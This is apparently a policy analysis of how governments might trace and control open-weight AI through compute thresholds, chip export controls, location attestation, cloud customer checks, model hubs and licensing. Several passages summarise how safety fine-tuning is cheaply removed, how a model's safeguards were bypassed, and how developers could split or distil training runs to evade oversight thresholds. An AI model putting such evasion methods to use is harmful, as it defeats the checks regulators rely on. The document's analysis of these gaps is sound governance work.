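Provenance tests can identify the model on a machine, but not the person who runs it. Somebody had to buy or rent that machine, however, so regulators can also try to control access to computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons why this approach attracts them. A large training run needs buildings and a power supply that outsiders can detect. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, which is impossible with a file that is already on BitTorrent. And regulators can measure computing power more easily than data or algorithms.

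The industry is also concentrated. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres. Only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States made the most advanced kind, and TSMC dominates. The Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing the circuits, and Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. A government with power over these companies can attach conditions to most new AI chips before anyone uses them.

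### How much computing does each job take?

The rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a model, 6 × weights × tokens, also works for fine-tuning, because the network does the same work on each token. About two of the six operations run the model, and four calculate how to change its weights. Running a finished model therefore takes about 2 × weights × tokens.

Suppose a person fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens:

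6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk is about two million times as high. The table compares this with other jobs for the same model.

| Job with an 8-billion-weight model | Operations | How far below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten examples (50,000 tokens, counting repeats) | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 billion times |
| Writing a million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 600 million times |
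| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2 million times |
| Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14 times |

A top gaming card can perform very roughly 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, one computer left on overnight can fine-tune a model on 100 million tokens in about 13 hours, although the owner would probably train an adapter to save memory. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take one card more than 3,000 years. To finish it in 100 days, a developer would need about 11,600 such cards, or a few thousand data-centre chips, working together. The developer would also need a building and a large electricity supply, and the seller would remember the order.

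The smallest job in the table may be the most worrying. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model with ten harmful examples for under $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the company had a customer account and a copy of the examples, but someone who does the same to downloaded weights leaves the company no such records.

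### Who may buy the chips?

Export controls are the most established hardware tool. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The rules define restricted chips by performance, and other controls cover the machines used to make them.

American policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited computing power by company and country across much of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. By April 2026 it had relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25% tariff on them, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

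Congress, by contrast, has been moving towards tighter controls on chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes bills that would give lawmakers more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. On 8 December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included three such measures, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts. Congress had not yet passed them, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that it was on track to do so within days.

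An export licence for a chip records the buyer and destination at the time of sale, which can help an investigator. It doesn't show where the chip goes next, who rents time on it or which model it runs.

### How large was the training run?

Training-compute thresholds determine which developers must report, but they don't restrict anyone's access to chips. The EU and California thresholds are in force, while the US federal one ended when President Biden's order was revoked.

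All these rules rely on developers' own counts. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has reported every run. Self-reporting still has some value, because a developer could get into trouble if an employee or a cloud company's bill contradicted a false figure, but it works best on companies with many employees and large cloud bills.

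A developer can also stay under a training-compute threshold honestly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts or outputs of other models, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more computing power when the model runs. The last needs no extra training. A model can write many answers and pick the best, or reason at length before it replies. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer. The EU and US thresholds that Ansari reviews do not count the computing used when a model runs.

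### Who rents the computer?

Of these tools, checks on cloud customers come closest to identifying an operator. Proposed "know your customer" rules, like those banks already follow, would require cloud companies to record the identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose of customers who rent many AI chips.

Cloud companies already record the type and number of chips each customer uses, the hours of use, the power consumed and the network traffic, in order to send bills and detect fraud. These records can also show roughly what a customer is doing. In one experiment, software using such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Those customers weren't hiding anything, though, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

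President Biden's 2023 order told American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models, but that duty ended when the order did. A newer Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). Remote access had been an obvious gap in the export controls, because a company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one abroad.

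If investigators trace an attack to a rented server, the cloud provider's verified customer record could save them months, even if it doesn't show which model the server ran. A company that owns its servers has no cloud provider to keep such a record.

### Where is the chip?

A chip can help prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

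maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer without extracting or copying the chip's secret key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

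The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for advanced AI chips. As drafted, it would allow these checks to use facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do the checks. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

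Nvidia's later actions support Foster. Since 30 November 2026 it has required newer cloud providers outside the United States to install its tracking software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system, called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses server data and signal delays. This is real progress against smuggling, but it depends on a supplier's terms of business, and a smuggler has no reason to install the software. The system gives investigators a chip's location, but if that is a data centre with 500 customers, they still need the customer records.

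### What can the chip prove about its work?

Attestation can verify more than a chip's location. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has a secret key that the manufacturer fused into it. The chip checks its own basic software when it starts and can sign a report on what it has loaded. A secure area in the processor keeps data private during processing. In principle, a developer could use these features to prove to a regulator that a training run stayed under a limit, or that a particular model passed a test, without handing over the weights.

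The same technique could establish the model link for a running service. If someone fine-tunes the model, its weights change and the attestation no longer matches. Filters and built-in refusals are much less useful here because the fine-tuner may have trained them away. But when Ansari reviewed four large AI providers in 2026, none let customers check through its ordinary interface that an answer had come from a particular model in a secure environment, although the underlying technology was already on sale.

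Engineers designed the H100's protections mainly to keep cloud customers' data separate. These protections don't stop an owner with a laboratory from attacking the chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they also did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which include all large training runs.

Researchers have proposed stronger versions. One would add a meter that counts operations, and another would slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", would put the AI chip and a supervising processor in a sealed case that erases the secrets stored inside if anyone breaks in. These are still designs. One estimate allows 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the new chips to spread widely, so a project that began now would reach wide coverage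 between 2032 and 2034.

### Three kinds of use

How useful these tools are depends on how much computing is involved. The table applies the four checkpoint questions to training a large model, running a model for many users, and running or altering one at home.

| Question | Training a large model | Large-scale inference | Small-scale inference and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What event becomes visible? | The purchase or rental of thousands of chips, and heavy power use | The rental of many chips, but usually not the model | At most, the purchase of an ordinary computer |
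| Whom can a government require to act? | Chip makers, cloud companies and the developer | Cloud companies and hosts | Almost nobody but the operator |
| What share passes through? | Nearly all training at the frontier | Probably most, but nobody has measured it | Almost none |
| What can people who avoid it still do? | Train smaller models, or alter ones they download | Use their own servers, foreign hosts or smaller models | Everything the model can do |

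The first column shows why computing power is so well regarded as a checkpoint. Even a developer that owns its data centre has to obtain the chips, and the data centre's power use is hard to hide. Inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power readings alone, but they can use the readings to decide where to look. They need permission to enter a data centre, but inspecting it requires no new technology.

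Large-scale inference is less conspicuous but still needs a lot of equipment. Suppose a service has 10 million users who each receive 10,000 tokens a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. That takes 2 × 10²² operations a day, or the full output of about 2,300 of the gaming cards above. In practice the service would need more, because chips seldom reach full speed when they generate text. A regulator can find the companies or people who sell or rent out that equipment.

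Ansari's *Beyond Training* is the most detailed study of what regulators could do at this stage. It rates 20 mechanisms, such as usage records, customer accounts, output filters and emergency shut-offs, and finds that 15 already have commercial products. This rating shows that a product exists but doesn't measure whether it would withstand someone determined to get around it. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state that runs its own service, and 17 fail outright. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven mechanisms and agreed on five.

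Providers that keep records may not keep them for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator who starts six months after an incident may find that a hosted model has left no more evidence than a local one.

The checkpoint fails almost completely in the last column. For models on consumers' own machines, Ansari suggests governing the hardware instead, but the hardware that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers is mostly in data centres. People who run small models at home use graphics cards and laptops sold for games and office work.

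The largest models are a partial exception, since running one privately still takes a server. Customer checks and sales records could therefore help trace misuse of the strongest open-weight models while they are too big to run on a desktop.

### What is wearing the checkpoint down?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ansari puts the reduction at about threefold a year on the most demanding tests. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take:

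10²⁵ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations in four years

That is close to the 10²³ operations that the European Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The computing used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing share of the big developers' models, while it misses capabilities that once required more computing than the threshold. Some experts want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. That would spare developers whose models are no longer exceptional, but it would do nothing about dangerous abilities in smaller models.

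Distillation is another way to avoid the cost of training from scratch. A developer can train a "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a product that stays below the threshold. Another company can buy access to a teacher and train its own model on the answers. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight student on a billion tokens of the teacher's text takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/200,000 of the EU's threshold. The teacher's provider may notice an unusual number of requests, but no rule based on training compute would alert anyone to the student.

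Smuggling weakens export controls more directly. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. I assume that the chips cost about $30,000 each, which makes around 5,300 of them, and that each can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Working together, they could then complete a 10²⁵-operation training run in under two months. The chips may never have been in one place, but a single network evidently moved enough of them for a run of that size.

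Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled in total. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the smuggling as large-scale, and Chatham House reports allegations of grey markets in Malaysia and Singapore. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that the diversion is small. Prosecutions can't settle the question because they cover only the smugglers who were caught.

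Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little for a network monitor to notice. These runs are still small. Training a model of 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Splitting a job between cloud companies is a more immediate problem, because each company sees only its own part. One analysis showed that a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. To detect this, providers would have to share customer data, and customers would have good reasons to object.

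### Amodei's case for controlling chips

In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a statement opposing bans on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which some US officials were reportedly considering. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban would miss the criminals and hostile states that worried him most, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

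Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. Amodei therefore wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips itself, so on this argument it can't train stronger models than the US without American chips. Amodei also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have.

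The other danger is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and Amodei accepts that open weights may carry more of this risk because nobody can easily monitor their use or withdraw them. The proposed answer is mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testing would have to be worldwide, including in China, which Amodei thinks may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

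The case for chip controls doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, though the company sells hosted models and would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Amodei also argues against the ban that would protect Anthropic most directly. Chatham House makes the more serious objection that DeepSeek built highly competitive models despite the controls by using its computing more efficiently. Amodei would attribute much of the Chinese developers' progress to distillation. Either way, chips alone don't determine who has a capable model. Chatham House would keep export controls but combine them with training thresholds, limits on inference and identity checks in the cloud, so that an adversary has to get around several barriers at once.

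Amodei claims only an indirect benefit against misuse, which is that developers beyond the reach of American law would train fewer dangerous models if they had fewer chips. This could reduce what people can download in future, but it can't help anyone trace a copy of GLM-5.3 that is already on a private server.

### Does restriction push AI out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make AI less safe. In this "open-weight paradox", people who lose supervised access to a capable model may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or private copies, where regulators see less. The paradox applies to restrictions that offer no good alternative, and Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more people visible to regulators.

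The evidence for this displacement is suggestive at best. Chip smuggling shows that some buyers evade controls, but not that the controls have reduced oversight overall. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Most of those tools are hosted, so their providers can keep logs. Many people also run models locally for privacy or to save money, and would do so regardless of the rules.

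The argument about poorer countries is stronger. Research from 2024 found public cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of the regions with these chips, and all other countries had 52. A health ministry without advanced chips can download a small model, adapt it to local languages and run it on ordinary servers. If it loses that option, it may have to send patients' data to a company abroad or do without AI.

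Gomes would leave the weights available and put the controls in the hardware, starting with three rules. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only as approved copies on chips that can prove what they are running. The hardware would have to check in regularly with a licensing authority and would lose some of its abilities if it missed the deadline. Regional bodies such as the African Union could do the checking, so that chip-producing countries would not control everyone else's machines.

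The rule about approved copies is hard to reconcile with the aim of openness. If a model can run only on machines that an authority has approved, people can download the file but can't freely use it. For the most capable models, that would be much closer to licensing than to what people now call open weights.

The check-in rule is more interesting for tracing because it could reach a machine that is normally offline. A chip can verify a licence without a connection, and the owner would only need to renew the licence from time to time, perhaps by physical delivery. Each renewal would give an authority a chance to confirm who has the chip. But to cover small models, the rule would have to apply to gaming cards and laptops, which would put millions of people who have nothing to do with AI misuse under a licensing authority. Similarly, lowering the size limit for training records enough to cover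 the 13-hour fine-tuning job would also cover a lot of ordinary academic and business work.

Chips that people already own would have none of these features. Gomes expects them to stay in use for years and compares the change to the phase-out of leaded petrol, when governments set stricter standards for new production and waited for older products to go out of use. But drivers of old cars eventually had to buy new fuel, while an old graphics card can keep running the weights its owner has already downloaded until it breaks.

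## Can model hubs and other distributors be the checkpoint?

To run a model on their own graphics card, a person first needs the model's weights. Most people get them through a few websites and programs run by companies with known addresses. A government could order those companies to check who downloads a model, refuse some requests or delete the file.

### From the developer to the user

A developer who releases a model usually uploads the weights to a hub such as Hugging Face. Other people then upload quantized and fine-tuned versions. Users can download a file from the hub's website or through a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. Many users never download weights and instead send requests to a third-party host. Others install a phone app that contains a small model, or copy the weights from someone who already has them.

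| Distributor | What it can check | What it can refuse or remove | What is still available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Who downloads, if it requires an account | Any download, or the whole release | Copies that people have already taken |
| Model hub | The uploader's account and the file itself | Uploads, pages and accounts | Private copies and other hubs |
| Download tool | Which model a user requests from its library | Entries in that library | Any file the user gets elsewhere |
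| Third-party host | The customer, the model and the requests | A customer, a model or a single request | Foreign hosts and private servers |
| App store | The app's developer and the app's behaviour during review | Apps | Websites, and apps from outside the store |
| Peer-to-peer network | Nobody is in charge, but anyone who joins can see the network addresses of people sharing the file | Nothing, though a website can delete its links | The file, as long as one person shares it |

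The host has the most control because it sees every request. A download tool such as Ollama has much less. Ollama can drop a model from its library, but the program also runs files from other places, and users could remove any block because its code is public.

A hub is in a better position than most investigators because it has the weights of everything it stores. It could compare each new upload with a model that it has banned. Counts by two research teams suggest that Hugging Face grew from about 2.14 million models in October 2025 to 3.03 million in September 2026, or roughly 2,700 a day. If a test for derivatives of one banned model had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about three uploads a day:

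2,700 × 0.001 ≈ 3

The hub's staff could check those by hand. Screening new uploads is therefore much more practical than searching the whole library, where the same error rate would produce thousands of false matches. But screening would mostly catch people who weren't trying to hide anything, because an uploader could disguise the weights, or encrypt the file and post the password elsewhere. The rules on missing licence records that Xu and colleagues simulated would also apply at the hub.

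### Two hosted models withdrawn in one evening

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its newest models, which people could use only through hosted services. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone.

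The government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the company's plan to bring Fable back gradually, while Mythos was cleared for release to American organisations.

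The directive worked, whether or not it was justified. One letter to one company ended access to a model with hundreds of millions of users, and the government could later reverse the decision. Its effect was also very broad, partly because Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. If it had known them, most Americans could have kept their access.

Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. The next day, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare treats both releases as responses to the directive. Z.AI can't have trained a model overnight, so the directive can only have affected the timing and advertising of its release. But the claim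 of access without borders was fair, since no government can switch off GLM-5.2 on a customer's own server by sending Z.AI an order.

### Eleven days in July

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and overtook Fable 5 on a popular coding leaderboard within a day. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 27 July, according to Just Security.

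American officials were already discussing restrictions during those eleven days. On 20 July, Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce. That was true of older Chinese models, which people had been copying for years. But K3's weights were not yet public, so Moonshot could still have withheld them, although no American agency could order a Chinese company to do so.

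Washington considered several measures that would have affected different parts of the route from developer to user. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply American technology to a listed company. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, but would not by itself stop an American from downloading K3. The administration also considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Sanctions can block payments and contracts, but people can download K3 without paying.

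A law that made American companies liable for hosting K3 would probably have had more effect, because of the model's size. At 4 bits per weight it needs:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 GB

That would fill the memory of 44 top gaming cards, so most people who want to use K3 need a host. Liability could have pushed American hosts to drop it. But their customers could have moved to hosts abroad, including Moonshot's own service in China, and companies with large servers could have run it themselves. The same rule would do much less to limit access to a model with 14 billion weights.

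American law was another obstacle. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that China's support for open weights takes advantage of the fact that the United States has no legal tools to regulate them after publication. American export rules generally don't cover technology that the public can obtain and freely pass on. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of some advanced closed models under export control, but exempted published weights because the Commerce Department had decided that the benefits of allowing publication without a licence outweighed the risks at the time.

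### What the distributors wanted

On 24 July, three days before K3's weights came out, a large group of companies published a letter urging the government not to prohibit open weights (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). More than 250 organisations signed it, according to Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026). They included Hugging Face, GitHub, Ollama, LM Studio and several hosts, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. Many of the companies that would have had to enforce a ban therefore publicly opposed one.

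The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix a model's flaws when they can examine it. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI signed after first staying out, while Anthropic did not sign.

Dario Amodei also opposed a ban, but thought the signatories were assuming too much about defence. In the July statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a dangerous virus, while defending against that virus could take years. Evidence from cybersecurity partly supports the signatories, since Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after hosted models refused to help. But software companies can send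 out a repair within days, and nothing comparable exists for a new virus. The balance between attack and defence probably differs between fields, which is a good reason to test models for particular dangers.

Several later proposals took roughly that approach. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (August 2026) recommends gathering evidence about the risks of Chinese models while taking direct action against China's AI developers. It rejects both banning the models and ignoring them. An article in Just Security suggests that all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, might have to pass safety assessments before entering the market. Hosts and businesses would have to follow such a rule, but it would be hard to apply to someone who downloads a model for private use.

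In September, Khawam concluded that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their models once they publish them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argued that the government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority. That could give ordinary users a better alternative to Chinese models, although a criminal would still choose whichever model was most useful.

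The debate had not produced a ban on open-weight models by 4 November, when Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over its own technology). On the same day, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a month later was the best open-weight model in the world.

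### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government can order Moonshot to keep a model private, and it has considered similar restrictions. Officials from the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release. By August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was moving towards a three-tier system in which developers could freely release basic models, stronger ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

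On 16 October, the ministry published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that 14 would go on a prohibited list and 26 on a restricted one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers AI models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and APIs (the connections that let one company's software use another's model). Technology that is already public would also be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

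The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American directive in June. The US government restricted access to two hosted models, and could restore that access later, while its export rules don't restrict published weights. China would control the transfer of the technology itself, which nobody can undo, without restricting hosted access. If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, the Chinese draft is better targeted. It also protects Chinese companies' foreign sales, since customers abroad could keep paying for hosted models whose weights never leave China.

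CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. That shift is still uncertain. The ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, and the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Companies had to register certain overseas transfers from 16 October, but Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later.

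### Models for sexual images of real people

In 2025 Civitai, a hub that specialises in image generation, removed a large group of adapters, each of which taught a general model to draw one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, counted almost 35,000 such models across Civitai and Hugging Face, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, some of them celebrities and others with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many of the publishers signalled that the models were for making intimate images without consent. Making a new adapter took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

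Such models already violated the hubs' terms of service. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face.

If the earlier count is close to the number of models Civitai removed, about one in seven of them was back on a large public site within two months. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different methods, and it leaves out private copies. Neither figure measures how many images people made before or after the ban. Users may have saved the most popular models first, in which case the ban reduced downloads by a smaller share than it reduced the number of available models.

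Still, the ban probably helped some people, such as minor celebrities. Ready-made models of them would have been harder to find, and casual users may have given up looking. The ban did little for a teenager whose classmate has 20 photographs of them and a gaming computer, because the classmate can make a new adapter at home and never upload it.

The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator. But a hub that hosts an adapter could argue that it stores a file and doesn't offer an AI system. The hub may still have to remove the file under other laws once someone reports it. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on the supply of apps or adapters.

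### Before the weights go out

Until release, one developer can hold every copy of a model. It can delay the release, change the model or cancel it without anyone else's cooperation. After release, each person who downloads the weights can make the same decision separately, and only one of them needs to share the file for everyone else to be able to get it. Casper and colleagues reported over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b. Suppose that those downloads left 3 million copies and that a recall persuaded 99.9% of the owners to delete theirs:

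3,000,000 × 0.001 = 3,000 copies left

Many downloads are repeats, so the real number of copies is lower, but even one copy would be enough. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore proposes a tiered system in which developers release more capable models openly only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

Such a system depends on tests, and open-weight models need different tests from hosted ones. CNAS reports that CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That difference is very important for a hosted model but less so for an open-weight one, because someone who downloads the weights can cheaply remove the refusals. Testers therefore need to know what an open-weight model can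 do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks itself.

The tests can also be wrong. CNAS warns that there are no reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so a harmful model might pass and then spread around the world.

Developers mostly decide for themselves how careful to be. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, because it is hard to monitor how the models are used afterwards.

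In a staged release, like Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, a developer gradually gives more people access while it can still watch what they do. Outsiders could test K3 as a hosted model for eleven days before its weights were public, but that is a short time to find serious dangers or repair the software that a model could attack. A longer wait helps only until a competitor publishes an equally good model. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, one cautious developer may not delay a capability for very long.

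A gated download is a weaker form of control. Users must give a name or accept terms before getting the weights, and the publisher may approve each request by hand. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers this way. About a week later, someone shared the weights publicly over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol. Meta could then use its list of approved researchers to identify people who might have leaked the model, but the list was of little use for finding out who was running it.

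Gating may still be useful for specialised models that few people want, such as those trained on dangerous biological data. A small group of known laboratories is easier to check, and fewer people might leak the file. A popular general model is much more likely to leak, and a large share of the people on its access list would have ordinary reasons for wanting it.

### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

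In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights might be unconstitutional. Under the First Amendment, courts are deeply suspicious of "prior restraint", which means requiring official permission before someone publishes. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

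People who oppose licensing can make a similar argument about weights. Researchers publish them so that others can study and build on them, and a government with the power to refuse a licence could use it against models whose political answers it dislikes. But weights differ from source code, which programmers write partly to explain to one another how something works. Training software produces weights automatically, and nobody can read ideas from a list of billions of numbers, so a court might treat the file more like a machine part than a book.

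*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This seems sensible, because the system would be more likely to survive if courts later decide that weights are speech, and developers would get a fair procedure either way.

The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time and bore the burden of proof, and a court had to review any ban promptly. For weights, this could mean giving an agency a set number of weeks to test a model, after which it must allow publication or prove the danger in court. The June directive against Anthropic would have fallen far short of this standard. The directive concerned access to hosted models, which may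 raise different legal questions. Still, Anthropic asked for a similar legal process, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The drawback of these protections is that some dangers take longer to test for than a court would allow. An agency that suspects a model could help someone make a biological weapon may also have trouble proving it in public without giving away the method. A court could hear that evidence in private, though this would make the process less transparent.

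The First Amendment limits the government, so a private hub can generally refuse to host a model without a court's approval. Voluntary removals like Civitai's therefore avoid much of the constitutional problem. But because no court is involved, a developer whose model a hub removes by mistake may have nobody to appeal to.

### Fitting duties to what distributors control

Rules for distributors can also fail simply because lawmakers imagine one company in charge of everything. Slater gives the example of a California law on children's ages, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025. It required operating system providers to ask for a user's age during set-up and pass an age range on to apps. Apple and Microsoft could do that, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system, come from small teams or volunteers and have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only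 contributed a piece of code.

Open-source developers explained the problem to lawmakers, who revised the bill. The new version applies to complete operating systems and consumer apps, but not to their components. It also exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

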